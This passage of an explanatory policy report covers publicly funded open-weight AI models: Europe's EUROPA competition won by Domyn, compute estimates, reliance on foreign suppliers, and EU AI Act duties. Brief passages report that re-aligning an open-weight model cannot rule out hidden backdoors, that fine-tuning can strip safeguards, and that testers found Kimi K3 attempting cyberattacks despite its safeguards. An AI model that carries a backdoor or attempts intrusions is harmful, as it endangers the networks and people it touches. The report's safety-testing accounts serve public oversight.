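# Publicly funded open-weight frontier AI models: legal duties, choice of developers and dependence on foreign suppliers

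## What open-weight models are and why governments pay for them

A publicly funded open-weight model is a large AI model that a government helps pay for and whose trained parameters anyone may download. Such support is recent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed projects meant to make a country more self-reliant in AI. The index has one entry for January 2023. By the middle of 2026 it had 184, across 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Most of the newest projects fund data centres and computing time, and only a minority fund models. A government that funds a model has to decide who builds it and on what terms the public receives it, and then ask how much foreign technology it still contains.

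### Weights, running and fine-tuning

A language model predicts the next fragment of text from the text before it. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that store what it has learned, and training adjusts them gradually to improve its predictions. A model the size of Meta's Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of weights, and the file that holds them can run to several hundred gigabytes, as AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* explains. To run the model, a user loads that file onto enough chips to do the arithmetic. A laptop can't run a model of that size, but a ministry, a university or a mid-sized company can.

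Whoever holds the weights can also fine-tune them, which means continuing the training on a smaller, chosen body of text, such as court rulings or text in a language that the original developer covered thinly. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an unreviewed draft on national AI capability, puts the cost of fine-tuning a national model in the single-digit millions of dollars, while estimates for a frontier training programme in 2026 run to hundreds of millions.

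The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet, so customers send text and get text back. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that European governments worry that they cannot inspect the weights or audit the model's behaviour, and that the vendor can withdraw access at any time.

### How open is "open"?

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer has usually published nothing about the training text or code. A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and either its training data or a full account of that data, which lets outsiders reproduce the model and audit it for bias. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reserves the phrase "open source AI" for something close to a fully open release.

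With only a model's weights, a government's engineers can run and adapt the model, but they can't rebuild it or check what went into it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building a fully open search system, points out that researchers can use safety training to "re-align" someone else's open-weight model so that it behaves well on their tests, but that this does not establish that every unwanted behaviour or hidden backdoor is gone.

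An open-weight model's licence determines what others may legally do with it. When Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, the Open Source Initiative objected that the model was not truly open source because its licence prohibited commercial reuse, according to PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI*. OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution.

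The European Commission (2025) set out which licences count as free and open-source in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the EU AI Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, or the developer loses the Act's lighter documentation requirements for open releases. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research, bans redistribution or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get a further licence. The developer may still ask for credit, require that modified versions carry comparable terms, and rule out uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, so long as the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups.

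Indirect charges also count against a developer. The Commission does not consider a model free if users can access it only through the developer's own paid website, or if it won't work without a paid support contract. Developers may still sell optional extras.

### Measuring a training run

The usual measure of a training run is the amount of arithmetic it took, in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on numbers, such as an addition. The Commission's guidelines give the formula

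C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the operations per second that one chip can do at its peak, and U the share of that peak that the run achieved. U is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, from a research group that keeps a database of models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs.

One of the Commission's own examples is a language model that took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50 per cent utilisation the sum is

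370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The Commission rounds this figure down to 6.5. At the same rate, training would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 H100s. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than that carries systemic risk.

Parameter count measures the size of the finished model, while FLOP measures the computation used to train it. For an ordinary text model, training FLOP is roughly C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) the model saw in training. A small model trained on a great deal of text can therefore take more computation than a larger one. The 370,000-hour model above has only 1 billion parameters, but it took about nine times as much FLOP to train as another of the Commission's examples, which has 3.8 billion.

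The rule is even less exact for a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its weights into groups and uses only some of them for each token. Epoch AI counts only the active weights. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train if every parameter is active, but about 1.8 × 10²⁴, a twentieth as much, if only 20 billion are active at a time. Both models have the same headline size, but only the first exceeds the EU's threshold.

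A model with 400 billion parameters is not necessarily a frontier model, though European funders have used the figure as an entry requirement. EuroHPC JU (2026), the European joint undertaking that buys and runs publicly funded supercomputers, invited developers to build models with "a computational capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters", a phrase that conflates size with computing. The same call favoured mixture-of-experts designs, for which the parameter count is least informative about computing. The frontier also keeps advancing. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so the amount of computing that produces a leading model one year soon produces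 only a middling one.

### Forms of public support

Governments pay in several ways, and most large programmes combine two or more.

- **Supercomputer time.** The developer gets hours on a public machine, with or without cash. This is EuroHPC's main contribution.
- **Grants.** The US National Science Foundation, or NSF, is putting $75 million into a project at the Allen Institute for AI, known as Ai2, to build fully open models for scientists.
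- **Prizes.** The public body sets a target and picks a winner. The European Commission did this in June 2026 when it chose a consortium called EUROPA to build a model in all 24 official EU languages.
- **Public institutions as developers.** No company stands between the state and the model. Switzerland's Apertus, which Swiss institutions trained from scratch, is the best-known case.
- **Partnerships.** A company carries part of the cost, which can include the computing. Nvidia is adding $77 million to the Ai2 project, slightly more than NSF. Nvidia sells AI chips, so it gains when more people train models.

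A developer that takes public money has duties under both the law and the funding terms. The legal duties apply to whoever puts the model on the market, no matter who paid for it. Under the EU AI Act, even a developer that gives its weights away must have a policy for respecting copyright and produce a summary of its training content. The Act does not require anyone to publish weights, but the funding terms of the European competition did. *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*, a notice from the Italian supercomputing centre CINECA, lists open weights and a minimum of 400 billion parameters among the requirements. A company training at its own expense could ignore these two requirements. The notice also asks for full alignment with the AI Act, so complying with the law is a condition of the prize.

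### Reasons and objections

Continued access became a much more persuasive reason for funding open-weight models in June 2026, when a US export order led the American developer Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer, because it could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones. Woodward and Rogoyski compare dependence on US models with dependence on GPS. Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States, though an ally for decades, kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis. Weights stored on a government's own servers keep working whatever a foreign government orders.

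This is a good argument for holding weights and having the machines to run them, but a government can get the weights by downloading a foreign model for free. The argument justifies paying for a new model only if foreign developers may stop releasing their best weights or foreign governments may restrict them. Woodward and Rogoyski think both could happen, and they advise keeping lawfully obtained copies rather than counting on being able to download them later.

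Language is a more straightforward reason. Commercial developers put less effort into small markets, so the EU insists on coverage of all 24 official languages and India supports models trained on Indian languages. Fine-tuning may well meet much of this need at a fraction of the price, though. Research is another reason. NSF says that building and studying powerful models now costs more than university laboratories can afford, which limits the questions academics can ask. This supports funding fully open models in particular, because scientists need the data as well as the weights to find out why a model behaves as it does.

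Governments also pay for open-weight models to support domestic industry. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists protecting home industries and jobs among the national interests that lead states to pursue their own AI, alongside control over technology and soft power. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by many companies, argues that open weights let firms avoid being locked into one supplier and create competition among model developers and cloud companies. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, so they would benefit from the policies they recommend, though their argument about lock-in may still be right.

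The first objection is cost. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI figures that Woodward and Rogoyski use. If that trend continues, a single run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The NSF and Nvidia contributions total $152 million for a whole suite of models. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual size at the frontier in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars.

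Most publicly funded models will therefore trail the frontier. CNAS finds that every state-backed model trained from scratch lags far behind it, and about two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Whether this matters depends on the task. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model did this better than Meta's Llama Scout. One translation task is thin evidence for a national programme, but it shows that a model well short of the frontier can still be the right one to use. Woodward and Rogoyski are more concerned about cyber defence, where a country's attackers may be using newer models.

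The last objection is that nobody can undo a release. The signatories of the Microsoft letter concede that developers cannot control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. British and American government testers reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and that it completed a simulated intrusion into a company network in one attempt out of ten. The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven out of ten, with their safeguards switched off for the test. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. That is probably right for well-staffed defenders, but it is little help to a small hospital running old software.

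This objection is stronger for more ambitious programmes. A state-backed model with 70 billion parameters adds little to what an attacker can already download. A publicly funded model that reached the frontier would add more, and some governments now say they want one.

### Dependence by layer

A publicly funded model can be built at home and still rely on foreign suppliers. For example, a ministry might pay a national university to build a model in a domestic data centre, under domestic law, but the team might use Nvidia chips and start training from the weights of Llama instead of from random numbers.

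It makes more sense to assess dependence separately for chips, computing services, starting weights, data, capital and model updates, because the answer differs between them. The data centre is domestic, so a foreign cloud company can't close the account. The chips will keep working, but buying more requires the consent of the government that controls their export. Nobody can take back the Llama weights, but Meta can decline to publish the next version, and the team doesn't know exactly what data the current one was trained on. Capital can also be foreign. India's programme includes a supercomputer that the United Arab Emirates financed.

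According to CNAS, most state-backed model projects that disclose their starting point fine-tune foreign open-weight models, and three-fifths of those foreign models are American, with Llama the most common. Chinese base models were largely absent before 2025, but projects in six countries now use them. Kazakhstan built its national model with direct technical help from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly on a base model that is not open.

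CSET calls this condition "partial sovereignty" and argues that policymakers should stop treating it as a failure to achieve full sovereignty. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, similarly concludes from the experience of India and the UAE that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China either. Even the United States relies on chips and chipmaking equipment from abroad.

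Counting by layer also makes it easier to see when a project has only moved a dependence. A national data centre built to avoid American cloud companies typically runs on American chips. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey of products sold as "sovereign", found that those from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI give customers more local control but often rearrange their reliance on these companies rather than end it. Training a model from scratch, as about 40 per cent of the model projects in the CNAS index now do, removes the reliance on foreign starting weights but not on foreign chips.

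## EUROPA: how the European Commission chose a developer

The European Commission chose the developer of its frontier model through a competition with a single prize. It opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge on 13 February 2026 and took proposals until 13 April. The winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The Commission had planned to publish the result in May but announced it on 19 June, eighteen weeks after the launch, which is still fast for the Commission.

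### The entry conditions and the choice

AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project that organises AI competitions, ran the contest. The prize is up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year, on one or more of its supercomputers. The winner also gets help from the AI Factories, the support centres attached to these machines. According to CzechCrunch's *Bude mít Evropa svůj ChatGPT?*, the prize includes no cash, so Domyn must find money for researchers and data elsewhere.

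CINECA published the fullest list of entry conditions:

- Applicants had to be companies established in the EU and under EU control. Universities and research institutes could join them, but a private company had to lead.
- They had to have developed models with more than 100 billion parameters before.
- They needed expertise in all 24 official EU languages.
- Their model had to have at least 400 billion parameters and a modular design, such as a mixture of experts.
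- They had to commit to the EU AI Act and to open science, including open weights and an open architecture.

The second condition must have excluded most of Europe's AI companies. DIGITAL SME's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* invited small technology firms to apply, but few small firms have trained a model of that size.

It is much less clear how the organisers ranked the proposals that met these conditions. The European Commission's call for proposals, *Turning strategy into action* (2026), specified a model "designed to outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of relevant tasks". It did not list the tasks or the scoring criteria, and CINECA referred applicants to a separate Guide for Applicants. The Commission's press release of 19 June, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), does not include the jurors' names, the scores or the number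 of other proposals.

The Commission did not name the losing applicants either, so the announcement does not show whether Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known AI developer, applied. Clubic attributes Domyn's selection over Mistral to its specialising from the start in models that run on the customer's own machines, which is what Brussels wanted. That may explain Domyn's appeal, but it is not evidence that Mistral applied. Mistral also had less to gain from the prize. According to aicentral's *Sovereign Compute*, it closed an $830 million debt package backed by 13,800 Nvidia chips in February 2026. Those chips provide far more computing than the winner receives.

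The licence is also unsettled. The published conditions require open weights and architecture, but they do not name a licence or expressly call for the training data. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, told Reuters in June that the model would be fully open-source and reproducible, and that companies and governments could run it at no cost (Marchandon, *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*). If "reproducible" means that outsiders could repeat the training, EUROPA would be a fully open model, which goes beyond the published conditions. Clubic noted at about the same time that nobody had publicly defined "open source" for this project. The nearest precedent is a 10-billion-parameter model that Domyn released in May. Its paper, *Domyn-Small* (2026), describes an open-weight model under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use.

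### The 2024 competition

AI-BOOST held its first contest, the Large AI Grand Challenge, in 2024. According to AI4Europe's *Large AI Grand Challenge*, each applicant had to be a small or medium-sized enterprise and a single legal entity, so consortia could not enter. Up to four winners would each get €250,000 and 2 million hours on graphics chips, which do most of the arithmetic in AI training. The winners had to train on one of two EuroHPC machines, LUMI in Finland or Leonardo in Italy, according to CINECA's *Large AI Grand Challenge*.

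*Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, published by CORDIS, the Commission's research information service, refers to five winning teams, although the rules provided for up to four. Each team had a year to build a model with at least 30 billion parameters, and then had to either release it under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish its research findings. A team could therefore meet its obligations without releasing any weights. Releasing them under a non-commercial licence would not have met the definition of open-source that the Commission adopted in 2025.

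The contest was the largest of the seven that AI-BOOST planned and, according to CORDIS, used half of the project's prize budget. Even so, each winner received a modest amount of computing. Two million hours on Leonardo's chips, which peak at about 312 trillion operations per second, come to roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation. That is enough to train an ordinary model with 30 billion parameters on about 4 trillion tokens, a substantial run but far below the frontier even in 2024.

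For the 2026 contest, the Commission raised the minimum model size more than thirteenfold, required experience that most small firms lack, and reserved the whole prize for one proposal.

### Domyn and the Fraunhofer institutes

Sharka founded Domyn in Milan in 2016 under the name iGenius. It sells AI to banks, governments and heavy industry, mostly to customers who want to keep the model on their own machines. Its partners in EUROPA are Fraunhofer IAIS and Fraunhofer IIS, two institutes of the German applied-research organisation Fraunhofer.

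Domyn says that it will train EUROPA from scratch. The model will have about 500 billion parameters and come out in 2027, according to *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign press reports. By late October 2026 Domyn had begun training on European supercomputers and planned to present the model in June 2027, according to Portfolio's *Bármikor lekapcsolhatják Európát az Egyesült Államok gigacégei* (2026), which cites an interview Sharka gave the *Financial Times*. That leaves about seven months for the main training run, fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, and testing. In June 2026 Clubic advised readers to treat the one-year deadline as an ambition, and that still seems right.

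Domyn already had two models above 100 billion parameters, which it described in April (Domyn, 2026). The older one, Colosseum-355B, has 355 billion parameters and was initially trained on 11 trillion tokens on Nvidia's cloud service. Domyn then trained it on another 2 trillion. Domyn does not make clear who carried out the initial training.

Domyn made the newer model, Domyn-Large, by shrinking the older one. Its engineers removed a tenth of the layers, narrowed the rest by about a tenth, and trained the smaller network to imitate the larger one's output. This reduced the model to about 260 billion parameters. Its scores on the company's tests fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points, with the largest drops in programming and in languages other than English. Domyn then trained it on about 50 billion more tokens to improve its grasp of specialist text and let it handle longer documents.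 The engineers wrote that they started from an existing model because training from scratch would have been too costly.

So Domyn's record at this scale consists of one very large model and a compressed version of it, both of which relied on Nvidia's cloud, software and methods. This record meets the condition as CINECA published it, but it is different from experience of designing a 500-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and training it from random initial weights on public machines. The models that Domyn has trained on public machines are far smaller. Domyn-Small had 10 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens in its first phase, which took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula. Domyn Edge, which the company released on 20 October, has 4 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

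Languages are the other weak point. Domyn gave extra weight to Spanish, Italian, French and German when it chose the text for Domyn-Large. Fraunhofer makes up for much of this. Its two institutes led the OpenGPT-X project, which trained Teuken-7B from scratch in all 24 official EU languages, with about half of the training text in languages other than English, according to The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model*. But Teuken has only 7 billion parameters, and a larger model needs much more text. Little is available in Maltese or Irish, and aicentral points out that adding parameters won't make up for missing text. Sharka said in June that he would ask European heads of state for data and expected the first agreements with governments within weeks. Court records, parliamentary debates and public broadcasting could help a good deal, if governments have the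 right to hand them over.

### Is Domyn under EU control?

The competition was open only to companies under EU control, and Domyn has prominent foreign backers. It told Reuters that its investors include G42, an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi, Eurizon Capital of Italy, Rabobank of the Netherlands and BNY of the United States. G42 has close ties to the Emirati state. It and one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds are partners in the investment company MGX, whose chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026).

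Domyn is also building a supercomputer called Colosseum in southern Italy with Nvidia and G42. *AI firm Domyn bets on regulated industries to chase $1 trillion future* (Sergie, 2026) reported that the company aimed to spend $10 billion on the project over three years. In August Domyn raised about $1.1 billion to expand the machine, roughly 90 per cent of it debt, according to *Milan's Domyn raises over $1bn Europe's largest AI round, mostly in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026).

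A foreign investor does not necessarily control the company it invests in. EU funding rules usually define control as the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through intermediaries. An investor with a small stake has no such influence unless it also holds special rights, such as a veto over the budget or the choice of managers. If the Frontier AI Grand Challenge applied the same test, whether G42 counts as controlling Domyn depends on the size of its stake and the rights that come with it. Domyn declined to give Reuters any details of its funding. *Transforming enterprises into AI organizations*, on Domyn's website, cites a June 2025 press report that puts Eurizon's stake at 2.6 per cent, but this does not reveal the size of G42's.

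The Commission must have concluded that Domyn met the condition, since it awarded the prize. That conclusion may well have been right. Nvidia is a supplier and technical partner, and a supplier does not legally control its customers, however much they need its products. A rule against all Gulf partners would also have been awkward for Mistral, which plans a large AI campus near Paris with Nvidia, MGX and the French state investment bank. But outsiders cannot check the Commission's conclusion without the shareholdings or its reasoning.

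Even if Domyn is found to be under European control, it could still need Nvidia's chips and G42's money. The winning company could also be sold later. In April 2026, the Canadian company Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, once Germany's leading hope for a home-grown AI company. The published conditions for EUROPA do not cover a foreign takeover of Domyn. If one happened after the model's release, the new owner would decide on any next version.

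### What 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC can train

The Commission expressed the prize as a share of EuroHPC's capacity, so its value in FLOP depends on the size of EuroHPC's machines. A simple illustration treats the share as 1,500 modern chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running all year at 35 per cent utilisation:

1,500 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million seconds × 0.35 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An estimate based on the machines' chips is lower. JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of that class, and MareNostrum 5 in Spain has about 4,500. Leonardo has nearly 14,000 older Nvidia chips that are a third as fast, and LUMI has about 12,000 AMD chips that are only slightly faster than Leonardo's. The four machines have a combined peak of about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic used in most training estimates. At the same utilisation, 2.5 per cent of that capacity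 would provide 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year.

The total will rise as EuroHPC brings new machines into service, such as Alice Recoque in France. But the award is for "up to" 2.5 per cent, so Domyn may get less. A range of 1.0 to 1.7 × 10²⁵ seems fair. The lower end equals the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold, so EUROPA could end up on either side of it.

Domyn doesn't have to spread its computing allowance evenly over the year unless EuroHPC requires it to. Using all of it in four months would take about 4,500 chips at once, nearly a fifth of JUPITER.

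This budget is enough for a model of the planned size if only some of its weights are active at a time. With 400 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, the training run needs about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The prize covers that between five and nine times over, and developers need this margin for experiments, failed runs and fine-tuning. An ordinary model with 500 billion parameters, all of them active, would need 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same 15 trillion tokens, or roughly three to four years of the prize. A modular design is therefore necessary on this budget, although the Commission's call presented it as a matter of efficiency.

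The prize also provides less computing than Domyn used to train its earlier model, Colosseum-355B. Its published dimensions are those of a dense model, so training its 355 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens would have taken about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Domyn's Colosseum cluster would add far more. Clubic puts it at 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Domyn claims more than 115 exaflops, or 1.15 × 10²⁰ operations per second, as Money.bg's *Ferrari на изкуствения интелект* reports. That is 20 quadrillion operations per second per chip, which matches Nvidia's best-case rating for very low-precision arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic a Blackwell chip peaks at about 2.5 quadrillion, so the comparable figure for the cluster is about an eighth of the claim. At that lower rate, the cluster would still deliver about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 35 per cent utilisation. It could provide as much computing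 as EUROPA's entire public allowance in three to six weeks.

That makes Colosseum an obvious fallback if the public share runs short. But Domyn also needs the cluster for its paying customers and has large loans to repay. A European model that used Colosseum would depend on a machine Domyn is building with an Emirati partner, although the Commission said it chose EUROPA to strengthen Europe's capacity to develop AI on its own infrastructure.

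| Computing | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|
| One winner's chip time in the 2024 contest | 8 × 10²³ |
| EUROPA, 2.5 per cent of the four largest machines for a year | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| EUROPA, 1,500 modern chips for a year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Colosseum-355B, all pre-training | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Domyn's Colosseum cluster for a year | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ |

EUROPA's computing budget is 30 to 50 times smaller than Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Leading developers rarely disclose training compute, and newer frontier models have probably used more. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every eight months, a thirtyfold difference takes about 40 months to close. On that trend, EUROPA's budget would be enough to match Grok 4 in late 2028, more than a year after the planned release.

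This comparison is crude, and there is good reason to think it is too pessimistic. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published at the end of 2024, was competitive with leading American models on many tests, although its final pre-training run took only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. EUROPA has several times as much compute and two more years of published research to draw on. However, DeepSeek's team had already trained several mixture-of-experts models. With this much compute, the skill of the team and the quality of the data will probably matter more to EUROPA than another 10²⁵ FLOP.

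Sharka argues that Europe has enough computing for the job because training a frontier model takes far less than serving hundreds of millions of users. Domyn's *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026) develops the point and proposes spreading the work of serving the model across all 27 member states. Sharka is right that the two needs differ, and open weights also help, since each ministry or company that runs the model supplies its own chips. But the difference does not prove that 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC is enough to "outperform state-of-the-art systems", which was the Commission's aim.

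### One winner or several?

The main argument for a single award is scale. According to aicentral, frontier training needs a concentration of computing that Europe's private markets have not assembled, and a government that divides its computing among many teams may end up with several models that nobody uses. In the 2024 contest, for example, none of the winners had enough computing for a frontier model. A single project also gives governments one place to send data and one model to test and adopt. A public competition can also require features that private investors have little reason to pay for, such as strong performance in Latvian.

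The size requirement alone does not justify choosing a single winner. A quarter of EUROPA's compute allowance, between 2.5 and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would still cover one final training run of a 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion active weights. Four winners could therefore each have trained a model of the required size, though with little compute left for experiments. Giving the whole allowance to one developer is still worthwhile in other ways, because it allows a better model and leaves more room for mistakes.

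The main objection is that the Commission has no fallback. aicentral says the design makes Europe's frontier strategy "dependent on one consortium's execution". Training runs fail, companies run out of money, and Domyn has taken on a billion dollars of debt while attempting the largest project in its history. The obvious remedy is a second award. EuroHPC has committed at most 2.5 per cent of its capacity to EUROPA, so another award of the same size would still leave at least 95 per cent for scientists and other users. A shortage of computing can't have been the reason for choosing only one winner, although the staff to support a second large project may have been scarce.

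Defenders of the award can reply that other European efforts exist. ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model* reports that OVHcloud, a French cloud company, has trained an open-weight model on public supercomputers, including JUPITER. Its chief executive, Octave Klaba, says Europe can't count on the generosity of other laboratories to keep publishing their models. OVHcloud's model has 7 billion parameters, about a seventieth of EUROPA's planned size, so it could not replace EUROPA. But OVHcloud's work shows that a second company can train an open-weight model on the same machines.

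Germany offers a closer comparison. SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is spending €125 million on new AI laboratories and started with ten teams. Each team can receive up to €3 million in the first stage, up to six teams can receive as much as €8 million each in the second, and up to three can receive as much as €15.5 million each in the last, according to SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI*. South Korea also eliminates teams in stages. This method costs more at the start, because the agency pays for teams that it will later drop, but it lets the agency judge work instead of promises. However, SPRIND wants companies that can compete over the coming decade, whereas the Commission wants one particular model in a year, which is hardly enough time for a three-stage contest.

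SPRIND has also told the public more about how it chose. SPRIND (2026) announced that applications came from more than 30 countries, that teams pitched at the end of June, and that an international jury of AI researchers, company founders and veterans of frontier laboratories selected the ten. The Commission can reasonably keep proposals confidential because they contain trade secrets, but that does not justify withholding the number of entries, the names of the jurors or the weight of each criterion.

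Domyn would also benefit if the Commission published the jurors' names and its rules on conflicts of interest, because this would remove doubt about Domyn's ties to CINECA. CINECA is a partner in AI-BOOST, which ran the competition, and operates Leonardo, where Domyn trained its smaller models. Domyn (2026) dates its work with CINECA to 2024. The Commission's announcement doesn't indicate that CINECA took part in the judging, and a company that has trained large models on European public machines is bound to know the people who run them.

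## The EU AI Act: what a developer must do to release open weights

Domyn's duties under the EU AI Act will depend on how much computing it uses to train EUROPA. Up to 10²⁵ FLOP, Domyn can release the weights under an open licence with few duties beyond having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. Above that threshold, it must also test the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, and the open licence no longer exempts it from any duties.

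The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring, until December 2027 or August 2028, but did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026.

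### Who counts as the provider

The Act's duties fall on the provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines, the provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering weights for download counts as placing a model on the market, even if the download is free. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers based inside or outside the Union.

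The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Domyn-Small took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, five times the threshold, so almost any language model that a government would fund is covered. The definition may still exclude a model above the threshold that can do only one narrow task, or include one below it with unusually broad abilities.

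A ministry that pays a contractor to build a model and then publishes it under its own name is the provider, even if no civil servant worked on the training code. For a consortium, the European Commission normally treats the coordinator as the provider, but accepts that the consortium itself may be. This suggests that the provider for EUROPA is Domyn, the coordinator.

Articles 53 and 54 contain the exemptions for developers who publish models. These are much narrower than the exclusion in Article 2(12), which open-source developers sometimes read as exempting them altogether. That paragraph, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes some "AI systems released under free and open-source licences", but a system is a product, such as a chatbot, and a model is a component of it.

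### Duties of every provider

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which carries the text in force since 27 July 2026, lists four duties:

1. Keep technical documentation on how the provider trained and tested the model, and hand it over if the AI Office asks. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
2. Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties.
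3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, and every provider must cooperate with the Commission.

EU law generally lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for computer analysis unless the rightholder has opted out. The copyright duty mainly requires providers to find and respect these opt-outs. They have to do this before training, because removing one publisher's articles from finished weights is close to impossible. The summary of training data must follow an AI Office template. It covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, but it doesn't include the data itself, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the model from it.

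Most large developers show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the Code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to prove to the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Domyn, Mistral, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The list does not include Meta, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, which have produced some of the most widely used open weights.

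The copyright chapter is slightly less strict for open releases. A company that sells access to a closed model is expected to forbid infringing uses in its terms of service. A developer that releases its weights under an open licence only has to warn users against such uses in the documentation, because a ban on particular uses could conflict with the licence.

### What an open licence removes

A developer that releases a model as free and open source does not have to prepare documentation for authorities or downstream companies, or appoint a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

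To qualify, the developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and how to use it. The licence must also meet the Commission's conditions described earlier. Llama's licence does not, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta.

A developer can also lose the exemption by taking payment for its model. Besides the indirect charges described earlier, Recital 103 of the Act mentions using people's personal data for anything beyond security, compatibility or interoperability. A developer would lose the exemption if it gave its weights free to universities but charged companies, or if it required users' data in return for access. Domyn could still sell optional hosting or consultancy around EUROPA.

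The French open-source consultancy inno3 calls the exemption largely formal because the copyright and transparency duties still apply. It also objects that the Act's definition does not guarantee access to the training data or a practical way to reproduce the model, and that it invites "open washing", in which companies market restricted models as open. The Commission's guidelines have dealt with the worst of the licensing problem by excluding licences like Llama's, but a developer can still keep its whole dataset private and get the same exemption as one that publishes everything.

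The exemption saves little work for a fully open model, because the team will already have published most of what the documentation would contain. It saves more work for a company that publishes its weights but not its methods.

### The step at 10²⁵ FLOP

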